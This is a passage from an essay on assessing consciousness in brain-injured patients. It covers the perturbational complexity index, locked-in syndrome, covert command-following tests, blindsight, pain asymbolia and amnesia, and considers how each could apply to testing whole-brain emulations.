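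A defender of levels of consciousness can reply that these abilities tend to return together after an injury, so one scale works well enough for assessing patients. It is also unclear how many dimensions of consciousness there are or how to identify them. But the argument for one scale relies on how patients usually recover, and an emulation's faults need not follow the same pattern. An emulation might represent a scene in full detail while its planning circuits did not use the information, or plan well while perceiving almost nothing. A single scale based on patients would be a poor way to rank such emulations. Even if there are levels of consciousness, it is a separate question whether a lower level would mean a lower moral status.

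### The perturbational complexity index

Because behaviour is such unreliable evidence, researchers have looked for a measure that does not require the patient to do anything. One of the best tested is the perturbational complexity index. Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, introduced it on the theory that a conscious brain is both integrated and differentiated: its regions affect one another, but they don't all do the same thing. They calculate the index in five steps:

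1. A researcher holds a coil against the patient's head and sends a brief, strong current through it. Ziemann, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, explain that the changing magnetic field induces an electric field in a small area of the brain near the coil, which excites the neurons there. The researcher repeats this about 200 times.
2. EEG electrodes on the scalp, 60 in the original work, record the brain's response over the first 300 milliseconds. Averaging over all the pulses removes most activity that has nothing to do with them.
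3. Software estimates which points on the cortex produced the recorded voltages. It then fills in a grid with a row for each point and a column for each moment, writing 1 where the response is statistically significant and 0 elsewhere.
4. A compression algorithm, similar to those that shrink computer files, counts how many distinct patterns it needs to reproduce the grid.
5. The software adjusts this count for the size of the grid and the proportion of 1s in it.

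The final score is

PCI = (c × log₂ L) / (L × H)

where c is the number of distinct patterns, L is the number of cells in the grid, and H is the entropy of the grid. H equals 1 when half the cells contain a 1, and approaches 0 as either symbol takes over. A completely random grid would score about 1, and a highly repetitive one would score close to 0.

Recordings from one volunteer show why the researchers wanted a measure of both properties. When she was awake, the pulse set off a chain of different responses across the cortex, and the score was 0.51. In deep sleep, the same pulse caused a brief response near the coil, and the score fell to 0.21. A stronger pulse in deep sleep spread across much of the cortex, but many regions switched on together for a few hundred milliseconds. The resulting grid was large but easy to compress, so it scored 0.23. A measure of spread alone would have wrongly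 indicated consciousness.

Casali and colleagues obtained these ranges from 52 people:

| State | People | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy and awake | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Deep sleep or general anaesthesia (same volunteers) | 24 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Partial sedation with propofol (same volunteers) | 6 | 0.34–0.42 |
| Unresponsive wakefulness | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
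| Emerged from the minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
| Locked-in syndrome | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |

No minimally conscious patient scored as low as any unconscious person, but the gap was only a hundredth of a point and the groups were small. Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016) reported a larger test in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*. They first tested 150 people, some healthy and some brain-injured, who could say whether they had been conscious. Some had been conscious but disconnected from their surroundings, as in a dream. A threshold of 0.31 separated the conscious from the unconscious cases without error. Among patients who could not communicate, 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients and 9 of 43 unresponsive patients scored above that threshold.

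The perfect result is less impressive because the team chose the cut-off to fit those 150 people. The result for minimally conscious patients is a fairer test. Sinitsyn and colleagues (2020) report a similar result from their own patients in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, where 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients scored above the cut-off, as did 4 of 11 unresponsive patients. Across the two studies, 13 of 54 unresponsive patients, about a quarter, had high scores. Those 13 couldn't report whether they were conscious, and Casarotto and colleagues say only that such patients may retain a capacity for consciousness that their behaviour doesn't express.

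Rohaut and colleagues worry that brain-based markers reproduce doctors' mistakes, because researchers usually train them on patients whom doctors have already diagnosed. This criticism mostly doesn't apply to the index, because its benchmark relies on people's own reports. But those reports can be wrong, since someone who wakes from deep sleep and remembers nothing may have had an experience and forgotten it. The index can also be wrong when the pulse lands on damaged cortex.

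Partly sedated volunteers score between waking and deeply anaesthetised ones, which fits the idea of levels. But one volunteer scored 0.46 in a stage of sleep from which she woke reporting a dream, and some minimally conscious patients scored higher than some healthy people who were wide awake. It would be odd to conclude that those patients were more conscious. The index is more convincing as a test of whether a brain is in a state that can support experience at all, a use compatible with Bayne, Hohwy and Owen's view.

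### Scoring an emulation

Researchers could apply the same steps to an emulation by making a patch of simulated neurons fire, recording what happened over the next 300 milliseconds of simulated time, and compressing the result. They would not need a coil, and no skull would blur the signal. But the cut-off of 0.31 would not automatically apply, for three reasons.

The score depends on the recording equipment. Casali's grids come from scalp recordings and an estimate of their sources. A grid made by recording every simulated neuron directly would differ in size and pattern, so its score would mean something else. To compare an emulation's score fairly with a human's, researchers would also have to simulate the skull and the electrodes.

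An emulation's background activity could also be wrong. A response counts as significant only if it stands out from the brain's earlier activity. In the fruit fly model of Shiu and colleagues, every neuron is silent until something excites it. In a human emulation built the same way, even a weak response would stand out, and the score could be misleadingly high or low.

The most serious problem is that all 150 people in the benchmark had living human brains. Their reports linked high scores to consciousness, but an emulation's reports could not, because both sides of the dispute would expect it to say the same things. A high score would therefore show only that the simulated cortex responds to a pulse as a conscious person's does. Whether the emulation also has an experience depends on which of the theories of consciousness already discussed is correct. On integrated information theory, proposed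 by Tononi, who also helped invent the index, an emulation on a conventional computer could score as high as a healthy adult and still feel nothing.

Slides published by the National Academies on using humans as a benchmark describe two opposite errors: granting consciousness because of a superficial similarity and denying it because of a superficial difference. The dispute about emulations is over whether the difference between cells and software is superficial, and a score can't settle that.

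A low score would be more useful. Suppose a woman scored 0.55 when awake, before her brain was scanned, and her emulation scored 0.22 in a properly matched test. The pulse might have hit a badly modelled region, so engineers would first need to try other places, as Sinitsyn and colleagues did when they took each patient's highest score across several sites. If every score was low, the engineers could conclude, without any theory of consciousness, that something important for waking brain activity was missing or wrong in the emulation. Anyone who already accepted that emulations can be conscious would then have some reason to think that this one was in a state like deep sleep.

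### Dormant capacity

A low score need not be permanent. Rosanova, Fecchio and colleagues (2018), in *Sleep-like cortical OFF-periods disrupt causality and complexity in the brain*, studied why the cortex of unresponsive patients reacts so simply to a magnetic pulse, even where much of it survives. They found that the neurons respond and then briefly fall silent, as they do in healthy deep sleep. The silence interrupts the chain of effects before a complex pattern can develop. None of the healthy volunteers showed this while awake. If such silences keep some patients unconscious, restoring a more wakeful state might bring back abilities that the injury had suppressed but not destroyed.

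*Behavioural improvements with thalamic stimulation after severe traumatic brain injury* (Schiff et al., 2007) describes a man who had been minimally conscious for six years after a head injury. Earlier scans had shown that much of his language network was intact. Surgeons implanted electrodes in his central thalamus, which helps to keep the cortex active. Over six months, the researchers alternated periods with the current on and off, without telling the examiners which was which. With the current on, the man was more alert, controlled his limbs better and could eat by mouth. He also began to name objects and speak intelligibly. He could not have relearned language in so short a time, so at least part of the ability must have survived the injury.

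This was only one patient, and the team had chosen him because so much of his brain still worked. Later results have been mixed. Chudy and colleagues (2018) treated 14 patients, some of whom regained consciousness. Those who had been minimally conscious did much better than those who had been vegetative, most of whom did not improve. The study had no control group, so some might have recovered anyway. In a 2023 trial, Schiff and colleagues stimulated the thalamus in people who had already regained consciousness but still had trouble concentrating. The five who completed treatment became about 32 percent faster, on average, on a standard test of attention and mental flexibility. This suggests stimulation can improve the functioning of a damaged brain but does not show that it can restore consciousness.

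Drugs can have similar effects. Amantadine increases the activity of the neuromodulator dopamine. Giacino and colleagues (2012) gave either amantadine or a placebo to 184 vegetative or minimally conscious patients in the months after a head injury. Those on the drug recovered faster during the four weeks of treatment, but two weeks after treatment ended, both groups had improved by about the same amount. The drug evidently helped patients use abilities they had or were about to regain, and there is little sign that it gave them new ones.

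These findings are most relevant to an emulation with accurate wiring but no neuromodulation. In deep sleep, levels of several neuromodulators drop and neurons become more likely to fall silent together, so such an emulation might be stuck in a similar state. Or it might be stuck in something like wakefulness if modellers fitted its neurons to recordings from a waking brain, because their settings would then include the effects of waking chemistry without representing the chemicals. Its score on a matched version of the index would help distinguish these cases.

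How closely such a silent emulation resembled the man with the electrodes would depend on how engineers had built it. Suppose the model included receptors for dopamine and the other neuromodulators, but the engineers had mistakenly set the levels of these chemicals to zero. Correcting the mistake would be rather like switching on the current, because the emulation would have had the capacity all along and engineers could restore it by changing a few numbers. If the model had no receptors, they would have to find out, or possibly guess, which neurons carry which receptors and how each one changes the cell's behaviour. They would be adding a part that the emulation had never had, and it would be much less clear that there had been a capacity to restore.

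## Awareness without behaviour

Locked-in syndrome is the best-documented case of awareness without behaviour. The usual cause is a stroke that damages the front of the pons, the part of the brainstem that carries commands from the cortex to the muscles of the limbs, face and throat. The stroke generally spares the cortex, the pathways that bring in sound and touch, and the circuits that keep a person awake. The neurons that move the eyes up and down lie higher, in the midbrain, so most patients can still look up or blink. *Assessing consciousness in patients with locked-in syndrome using their EEG* lists head injury and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the neurons controlling movement, as other causes.

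Patients with locked-in syndrome can communicate through any voluntary movements they still have. A carer reads out the alphabet and the patient blinks at the right letter, or a camera follows the patient's gaze across a keyboard on a screen. Neurologists call the syndrome classic if only blinks and vertical eye movements remain, incomplete if the patient has some other voluntary movement, and total if the patient has no voluntary movement.

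### How locked-in patients rate their lives

Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011), in *A survey on self-assessed well-being*, sent a questionnaire to 168 members of a French patients' association. Each patient rated their present well-being from −5, as bad as the worst period of their life, to +5, as good as the best period before they became locked in. Sixty-five patients, who had been locked in for a median of eight years, gave usable answers. The team counted as happy the 47 (72 percent) who rated themselves at 0 or above, with a median of +3. The other 18 had a median of −4.

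Those 65 were only 39 percent of the people invited. Another 77 never replied, and the team excluded 26 for incomplete answers. In the extreme case that every missing patient was unhappy, the happy share would be 28 percent instead of 72. The excluded patients reported more pain than the others, and Bruno and colleagues think most of the biases made the result look better than it should. A helper had to relay each patient's answers, which may have discouraged complaints. Even among the happy patients, only half wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped. But only four of the 59 patients who answered a question about euthanasia, then illegal in France, wished for it.

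Patients who had been locked in for longer tended to be happier, perhaps because they had adapted or because unhappy patients had died sooner. A later survey leaves both explanations open because it covers only the patients who stayed in the study. Of the 67 patients who took part in 2007 (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023, *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*), 39 remained. Nearly 75 percent of those 39 reported a stable or improved quality of life between 2007 and 2013, according to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*.

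In the 13 studies that Yoshiki and colleagues reviewed, carers and health professionals tended to rate patients' psychological quality of life lower than the patients did. Other people can also miss patients' suffering. In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 25 of 51 patients reported pain, and most of them had not told clinical staff about it.

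This is some reason not to assume that a thinking emulation without a voice would be miserable, but a weak one, because everyone in these surveys could communicate. More than half of the patients in the 2011 survey had recovered some speech, and those who had were more likely to be happy. Nobody can survey people who have no means of communication, and an emulation with no working output would be in the same position.

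### When no movement remains

Some people with ALS lose even their eye movements and become completely locked in. In *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient*, Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues (2022) tried to communicate with one such patient, a man in his thirties, by placing two grids of 64 tiny electrodes each in the parts of his cortex that control movement. When they asked him to attempt or imagine moving his hand, tongue or foot, they found no consistent change in the recordings.

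After nearly three months they tried another method. A computer converted the firing rate of a few neurons into a tone that rose when the neurons fired faster, and the man tried to match it to a target tone. He could alter the tone on his first attempt and match the target 12 days later. He then held the tone high for yes and low for no, and spelled words by accepting or rejecting letters that a synthetic voice read out.

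The team ran sessions on 135 days. On 28 of them the man did not match the tones well enough to go on to spelling. He tried to spell on the other 107 and produced intelligible text on 44 of those, at about one character a minute. Most of the messages concerned his care, such as the position of his head, but he also asked for a beer and invited his four-year-old son to watch a Disney film with him.

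The researchers' record gives some reason for caution. In 2019 the German Research Foundation (DFG), a public funder, imposed sanctions on two of them, Niels Birbaumer and Ujwal Chaudhary, over two earlier papers on completely locked-in patients. According to the DFG's *Scientific Misconduct* (2019), the pair wrote that they had filmed every examination when they had not, and left out much of their data without making this clear. Birbaumer sued, and the two sides settled in 2022 without a final court ruling on the allegations (DFG 2022). The DFG did not judge whether such patients can communicate, and the earlier papers used sensors outside the skull, not an implant.

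The spelled messages are better evidence than yes-or-no answers. Three of the researchers themselves judged which messages were intelligible, but random choices among letters would almost never produce a request for curry with potatoes. The case is therefore good evidence that one man with no usable movement was aware and had plenty to say.

Other patients at this stage may have lost awareness along with movement. In *Disorder of consciousness rather than complete Locked-In Syndrome*, Gobert, Merida and colleagues (2025) examined two people with ALS who had stopped communicating. One had followed simple commands in an earlier test but did not a year later, and the other showed no sign of following them. Both had shrunken brains that used unusually little energy. Gobert and colleagues suspect that the disease had also destroyed their consciousness, but say they cannot prove it.

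They had also asked both patients to answer questions by listening to one of two streams of spoken words, while EEG picked up which stream the patient was attending to. Neither succeeded. In earlier trials of this interface, 17 of 18 healthy volunteers scored above chance, but three patients with locked-in syndrome from brainstem injuries, which leave awareness intact, could not use it either. Failure was therefore only weak evidence that the two ALS patients were unaware. For one of them, the software separated yes from no well in the recordings used to set it up but failed on new questions, which suggests that it had learned accidental features of those recordings (overfitting).

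An implant can work much better while the patient can still move a little. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* describes a man with ALS who could still move slightly and whose speech was severely slurred. Software turned his attempts to speak into text with 97.5 percent accuracy. *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces* reports that another patient used a simpler implant at home for about seven years, but Gobert and colleagues observe that it failed at about the time the patient lost reliable movement. Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that the disease itself, or the long absence of signals from the muscles, may make neurons harder to control at will. An emulation without a simulated body would also lack those signals, so its output might be harder to decode than engineers would expect from its intact wiring.

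### Commands in the scanner

Because an implant requires surgery, researchers who want to know whether a silent patient is aware usually ask the patient to do a mental task instead and look for its effect on brain activity. Adrian Owen and colleagues published the first success in 2006. They placed a 23-year-old woman diagnosed as being in a vegetative state in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, which shows where the brain is active by tracking changes in blood oxygen. They asked her at some times to imagine playing tennis and at others to imagine walking through the rooms of her house. In healthy people, the first task activates an area that helps to plan movement, and the second activates areas used for finding one's way. Her brain activity was indistinguishable from theirs in both tasks.

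Owen had designed the test to answer sceptics. As Scientific American's *Do Brain Scans of Comatose Patients Reveal a Conscious State?* recounts, he had already found that an earlier patient's brain responded to the meaning of ambiguous sentences, but neurologists kept asking whether the man was conscious, since a brain might process speech automatically. Some critics objected that the word "tennis" might also trigger an automatic response. Owen's team replied that such a response would fade within seconds, whereas the woman's brain activity lasted throughout each half-minute task and stopped when she was told to rest.

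In 2010 Martin Monti, Owen and others gave the same test to 54 patients, and five responded. Further bedside examination found some sign of awareness in three of the five. One man then used the two tasks to answer six yes-or-no questions about his family, with tennis for yes and the house for no. He answered five correctly, and the scan showed no clear response to the sixth. A reflex to the word "tennis" could not have produced these correct answers. Informed consent requires much more than answering yes or no.

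The test also misses some people who are aware. Many of Monti's minimally conscious patients did not respond in the scanner, although they had shown awareness at the bedside. Hawkins mentions a woman who failed a similar test but said after she recovered that she had understood the task and tried to do it.

EEG is cheaper than fMRI and works at the bedside. In 2011 Damian Cruse and colleagues asked 16 vegetative patients to imagine squeezing their right hand or moving their toes whenever they heard a tone. The researchers trained a program to distinguish the two tasks using part of each person's recording and tested it on the rest. It did better than chance for three of the 16 patients and nine of 12 healthy volunteers.

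Andrew Goldfine and colleagues re-analysed the recordings in 2013 and disputed the result. The original analysis treated the trials as independent, but patients did each task in blocks, and trials in the same block share the same level of alertness, muscle tension and electrical noise. Twenty such trials may contain little more information than one or two, so a test that counts them as 20 will find a significant result too easily. Once Goldfine's team allowed for this and for the number of patients tested, none of the three results was distinguishable from chance. Cruse's team defended its analysis in a published reply.

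Reviews of this research do not resolve the dispute. Schnakers, Hirsch and colleagues (2020), in *Covert Cognition in Disorders of Consciousness*, judged 72 percent of the studies they analysed to be at high risk of bias, but rated Cruse's among the better ones. Their checklist covers matters such as patient selection and the original diagnosis, but is not designed to detect trials that depend on one another. The proportion of patients who responded ranged from 8 to 71 percent across the 25 studies, partly because tasks and methods differed so much.

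The largest study so far, by Bodien and colleagues, combined results from 353 adults at six centres. Of the 241 patients who did not follow commands at the bedside, 60 (25 percent) followed them on fMRI or EEG. Of the 112 who did follow commands at the bedside, only 43 (38 percent) also followed them on fMRI or EEG.

The 241 patients behind the 25 percent figure included some in a minimally conscious state "minus", who did not seem unconscious. The published percentages imply that about 28 of roughly 140 patients in a coma or vegetative state (20 percent) responded, compared with about a third of the "minus" group.

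In the study, 61 of the 122 patients who had both kinds of test responded, compared with 42 of the 231 who had only one. Having two chances to pass would raise the rate, but so could differences between the centres that used both methods and those that did not. The rate of covert responses varied from 2 percent at one centre to 45 percent at another.

### What a negative result is worth

The 38 percent figure gives a rough measure of how often the tests miss someone. All 112 patients in that group had obeyed a command or spoken intelligibly at the bedside. Suppose that all of them could follow commands. The tests then detected 38 percent of the people who had the ability, a proportion that statisticians call the sensitivity. Suppose too that the sensitivity was the same among the 241 unresponsive patients, and that nobody without the ability ever passed. If *t* is the true share of the 241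 who could follow commands, then

0.25 = 0.38 × *t*

so *t* is about 0.65. On these assumptions, about 156 of the 241 could follow commands, and the tests missed 96 of them.

By the same figures, a failed test is weak evidence that a patient can't follow commands. If 100 of 200 patients can follow commands, 38 of them pass and 62 fail, as do all 100 who can't. So 62 of the 162 patients who fail, or 38 percent, can follow commands. A failed test therefore lowers the probability from 50 percent to 38 percent, which matches the sensitivity only by coincidence. If the starting probability is 65 percent, as the first calculation implies, a failed test lowers it to 53 percent, and the patient is still more likely than not to be able to follow commands.

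Both results depend heavily on the assumptions. The table's third column gives the share of the 241 who could follow commands, and the fourth gives the probability for a patient who fails, starting from 50 percent.

| Sensitivity | Positive results among people without the ability | Share able to follow commands | Probability after a failed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | None | 65% | 38% |
| 38% | 5% | 60% | 39% |
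| 38% | 10% | 52% | 41% |
| 70% | None | 36% | 23% |
| 90% | None | 28% | 9% |

The sensitivity is the weakest of the assumptions. Bodien and colleagues point out that the scanner tasks probably require more short-term memory, attention and persistence than a single command at the bedside, so many of the patients who obeyed at the bedside may have failed in the scanner because their thinking was impaired. An unresponsive patient whose only problem is paralysis might do as well as healthy volunteers, 70 to 100 percent of whom passed, while one with worse damage might do less well than the bedside group. One figure is unlikely to apply to both, or to centres whose methods differed as much as these did. With only 112 patients, the true sensitivity could also plausibly lie anywhere between 29 and 47 percent, and that uncertainty alone would put the share able to follow commands between 53 and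 85 percent.

The assumption of no false positives is also open to doubt. The six centres set strict thresholds to avoid them, but that does not rule them out, and Cruse's case shows how a significance test can be too lenient. In patients who had both tests, fMRI and EEG agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance. The usual measure of agreement, on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was between 0.02 and 0.04. Agreement this low could result from patients' changing alertness, from tests that miss most of the people they should detect, or from false positives.

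Bodien's patients were also not a random sample. Those in the later stages had survived their injury and had access to a research hospital. The 65 percent figure therefore illustrates how much a poor test can miss, but it is not a reliable estimate of the proportion of unresponsive patients who are aware.

### Following commands and being conscious

To pass one of these tests, a patient has to hear the instruction, understand the language, remember the task, want to cooperate and keep doing the task for several minutes. Someone can be conscious without being able to do all of this. A patient with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, might be awake and in pain but unable to understand an instruction to imagine playing tennis. Babies and people who are dreaming would also fail.

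Such obstacles are common. Pincherle, Rossi and colleagues (2020), in *Early discrimination of cognitive motor dissociation from disorders of consciousness*, reviewed the records of 49 people with recent severe brain injuries and found that 37 had a condition that could hide awareness. Twelve had aphasia. Another 13 had frontal akinetic syndrome, in which damage to the frontal lobes leaves people apparently alert but hardly able to start an action. The Coma Recovery Scale-Revised classified nine of these 13 as unconscious, yet all 13 had recovered consciousness by the time they left the unit. Someone who cannot start a movement may well also be unable to start imagining one.

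Pincherle and colleagues also examined small movements more closely and detected what they call residual cognition in 26 of the 37 patients whom the usual scale had classed as unresponsive. This figure is less secure because one of the positive signs is a single grimace in response to pain, and many neurologists regard grimacing as a reflex.

A positive result on fMRI or EEG is much stronger evidence of consciousness. Imagining something on request for half a minute, several times over, takes understanding and effort, and it is hard to see how a person could do that while experiencing nothing. A positive result also predicts recovery. Hawkins describes one group of recently injured patients in which, a year later, those who had passed were over four times as likely as the other unresponsive patients to manage without a carer for at least eight hours a day. This is evidence that the tests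 detect something real in the brain, but it does not prove that the patients were conscious when tested.

Researchers disagree on what to call patients with covert awareness, and some of the names imply more than the tests show. Schnakers, Bauer and colleagues (2022), in *What names for covert awareness?*, counted 25 names in the literature. "Functional locked-in syndrome" suggests that the patient's mind is largely intact, as in the true syndrome, and two researchers who discussed the name wanted to reserve it for patients who can communicate reliably through brain signals. "Cognitive motor dissociation" is more cautious, because it implies nothing about how much of the mind is intact.

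### Testing an emulation that cannot answer

Suppose an emulation can hear and understand speech but has no working output. Engineers could ask it to imagine playing tennis and read the response of each simulated neuron. An fMRI scanner, by contrast, measures changes in blood oxygen over several seconds, in blocks of tissue that each contain hundreds of thousands of neurons.

However, the template for imagined tennis comes from healthy volunteers. A faulty emulation might understand and obey the instruction but imagine tennis with activity in an unusual place or at an unusual speed, and so fail to match the template. Similarly, Chaudhary's patient was aware, but his attempts to imagine movement left no recognisable trace in the recordings.

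It would be better to use recordings of the same person, made before the scan that produced the emulation. But modellers might have used those recordings to build it. They might, for example, have adjusted the strengths of a woman's simulated synapses until the model reproduced her recorded response to the words "imagine playing tennis". The emulation would then show the right pattern whenever it received those sounds, even if it understood nothing.

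The number of neurons in a brain can also produce false positives. Suppose engineers run 20 trials, with yes and no in random order, and search the model for neurons that fire on every yes and stay silent on every no. A neuron with an even chance of firing on each trial would match the sequence about once in a million tries (1 in 2²⁰). In a model with 86 billion such neurons, about 82,000 would match perfectly. Real neurons are neither random nor independent, so the true number would differ, but engineers who search a whole brain for a yes signal will nearly always find one. Gobert and colleagues ran into overfitting with only 22 electrodes.

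A credible test would have to guard against both problems. The modellers would need to finish adjusting the emulation before the test and keep recordings of the test tasks out of the fitting. The engineers would use one set of trials to choose which neurons to read, then test that choice on new trials without changing anything. The new trials would also have to start from different states, because counting near copies as separate trials would repeat the mistake that Goldfine's team found in Cruse's statistics.

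For each question, the testers could choose at random whether imagining tennis meant yes or no and tell the emulation which. A fixed link between a sound and a pattern of activity would then give wrong answers about half the time. The questions should be ones whose answers the modellers couldn't have built in, such as which of two objects a simulated camera had just shown. Questions about childhood would be less useful at this stage, since a wrong answer might only mean that the emulation had lost the memory.

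The testers would also need to know how often the test was wrong. To estimate false positives, they could run it on versions of the model with scrambled connection strengths, or give the unscrambled model its instructions in a language the original person never learned. Any answers the test detected would be errors. To estimate sensitivity, they could use a talking emulation and hide its speech from the people who read its neurons. Cutting off its voice would also work, but if the emulation was conscious, this would leave it in something like locked-in syndrome.

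Before treating a failure as meaningful, the engineers would have to rule out simpler causes. The sound might not be reaching the simulated language areas, so they should check this and also try written instructions. The emulation might be in a state like deep sleep, which the complexity index could help to detect. They could also try the method that worked for Chaudhary's patient and play the emulation a tone that follows the activity of its own neurons. But he took days to gain reliable control of the tone, and an emulation with frozen connections might never learn to do so.

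Success would show that the emulation understood instructions and could act on them. Judging whether it was also conscious would still depend on disputed theories of consciousness.

Failure would be harder to interpret because, as with patients, the test's sensitivity has to be measured in other subjects. Suppose a silent emulation had a 50 percent chance of being able to follow commands before the test. If 90 percent of talking emulations passed, a failed test would lower that probability to 9 percent. But the silent emulation might have faults that the talking ones lacked. If those faults reduced the test's sensitivity to 38 percent, a failed test would lower the probability only to 38 percent. Without a talking emulation that had the same faults, the engineers could not tell which sensitivity to use.

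## What focal brain damage separates

When a silent emulation fails a test, any of its faults could be the reason. People with damage to one part of the brain are easier to learn from, because most of the brain still works. If a stroke destroys one ability and spares another, the spared ability can't depend on the lost one. Neuropsychologists call this a dissociation, and a single well-studied patient can establish it. Reasoning from abilities that disappear together is riskier, because a stroke damages tissue that shares a blood supply, which often includes neighbouring areas that do unrelated jobs.

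### Blindsight

People who lose part of the primary visual cortex, the area at the back of the brain that receives most signals from the eyes, say they see nothing in the matching part of their view. Some can still respond to what is there. According to *A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing*, Pöppel, Held and Frost were the first to show this, by asking such patients to guess where a light was and point to it. Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues named the ability blindsight and studied it in a man called DB. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* reports that DB's eyes moved only roughly towards a light he said he couldn't see, but he could point to it accurately, especially if it was large. He also did much better than chance at telling an X from an O.

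*The nature of blindsight* describes two rival explanations. Either people with blindsight perceive things without being conscious of them, or they have conscious vision so faint that they don't report it. Faint vision could make a patient seem blind and still guess well if he is cautious about reporting what he sees. Suppose that a flash raises activity in his visual system by one standard deviation, on average, above its random background. If he has to choose which of two places flashed, and picks the one with more activity, he will be right 76 percent of the time. If he says "I saw it" only when activity is at least 2.5 standard deviations above the background average, he will report only 7 percent of flashes.

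Some experiments support this explanation. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, reproduced the usual signs of blindsight in one patient, but when they let the patient grade the clarity of each experience, the results looked like degraded conscious vision. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* reports that blindsight seems to disappear in studies that use a four-step scale, from no experience to a clear one. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, tested a woman who had lost her entire left primary visual cortex. Whether she seemed to have blindsight or degraded conscious vision depended on how they measured her awareness.

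*From Cortical Blindness to Conscious Visual Perception* lists other results that are hard to explain by caution. Performance on certain stimuli is better on the blind side than on the normal side. One patient, asked to avoid naming a target's position, did worse as the target's contrast rose, although a stronger conscious impression should have helped him. Patients are also better at choosing between two options than at detecting whether anything is there, and the gap is larger than ordinary faint vision would predict. Caution affects how often someone says yes, but it shouldn't affect how well they can tell a light from darkness. In some patients, surviving islands of visual cortex explain the remaining ability, so blindsight may not have a single cause.

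Blindsight separates the use of visual information from the experience of seeing, or at least from the willingness to report it. An emulation with a badly reconstructed visual cortex might sort pictures correctly while saying that it saw nothing. Some blindsight may be unconscious, so correct sorting would not show that the emulation had visual experiences. But blindsight may instead be faint conscious vision, in which case the emulation might have such experiences despite denying them. Engineers could at least ask it to rate its visual experience on a graded scale. On either explanation, the patient DB was awake and could hear, feel and talk, so his loss affected only one part of his experience and gave no reason to doubt that he was conscious.

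### Pain asymbolia

Some people with brain damage can tell when something is painful but seem not to mind, a condition called pain asymbolia. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* puts the number of reported cases at about 30. The damage often includes part of the parietal lobe and the adjacent insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain.

*Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain* (Griffith and Kind, 2023) reviews the evidence. The most careful comes from six patients whom Marcelo Berthier and colleagues examined in 1988. The examiners applied heat, squeezed tendons, pricked the skin and threatened the eyes with needles. The patients barely flinched and never complained, and some laughed. The team also gave three of them electric shocks of rising strength. On average the shocks began to hurt at 5.1 milliamps, compared with 3.9 for five healthy people. This difference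 was not statistically significant, though with so few people the team could easily have missed a real one. But the gap between the point where a shock began to hurt and the point where it became intolerable was over 600 percent larger in the patients.

The philosopher Nikola Grahek concluded that people with pain asymbolia feel pain without its painfulness. Colin Klein, in *What pain asymbolia really shows* (2015), argues that they have lost a general capacity to care about their bodily integrity, and that the pain itself is unchanged. Klein's view fits their indifference to threats, which cause no pain. It also fits the observation in *Pain suffering and the self* that Berthier's patients seemed unconcerned about their condition and unable to learn to protect themselves.

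Griffith and Kind doubt that patients with asymbolia are in pain. Much of the evidence that they are comes from what patients said, and many of them had trouble understanding language. In the original report, from 1928, an examiner pricked a woman's hand and asked whether it hurt, which invited a yes. She said that it did, but that she didn't know what it was, and that perhaps her heart hurt. In a later group of ten, five patients recovered from asymbolia as their understanding of language returned. Two said they remembered the examiner hurting them but had not felt it.

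Defenders can reply that some patients had no language problem, and that anyone whose pain had changed so much might struggle to describe it. The anatomy is also uncertain. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes a patient who had lost much of the insula, anterior cingulate cortex and amygdala on both sides and still found pain distressing. According to the paper, no study has replicated Berthier's finding of asymbolia after insula damage.

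If Grahek or Klein is right, asymbolia separates recognising pain from suffering because of it. Asymbolic patients can still be cheerful, so they keep some capacity for good and bad experiences. An injury still harms them, perhaps more than it harms others, because they don't avoid it. A similar emulation would say "that hurts" when its virtual hand touched a stove, and leave the hand there. Neither its words nor activity in its sensory pathways would be good evidence that it was suffering. But its calm wouldn't prove that it wasn't, because the fault might be in the circuits that produce wincing and complaint. Because the anatomy of asymbolia is disputed, engineers could not settle the question by checking one region.

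### Dense amnesia

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed most of the hippocampus and some nearby tissue from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat severe epilepsy. Molaison, then 27, could no longer form lasting memories of events, and he lost some memories from the years before the operation. He remained intelligent, talked normally, and could hold a number in mind for as long as he kept repeating it. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He became good at it over three days, though each day he had no memory of trying it before.

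Feelings can also outlast the memory of their cause. In 2010 Justin Feinstein, Melissa Duff and Daniel Tranel showed sad and happy film clips to five patients with damage to the hippocampus. The patients soon forgot the clips but remained sad or happy.

Researchers disagree about whether amnesia affects anything besides memory. Endel Tulving studied a man, K.C., who could recall no event from his own life and said his mind was blank when asked what he would do the next day. Tulving concluded that K.C. had lost a form of consciousness, the sense of himself as existing through time. In 2007 Demis Hassabis and colleagues found that most of their patients with hippocampal damage could imagine new scenes only in fragments. Larry Squire and colleagues reported in 2010 that their own patients could imagine the future normally, and suspected that damage outside the hippocampus explained such failures.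 On either account, patients with amnesia still have experiences in the present but lose the ability to connect them into a remembered life.

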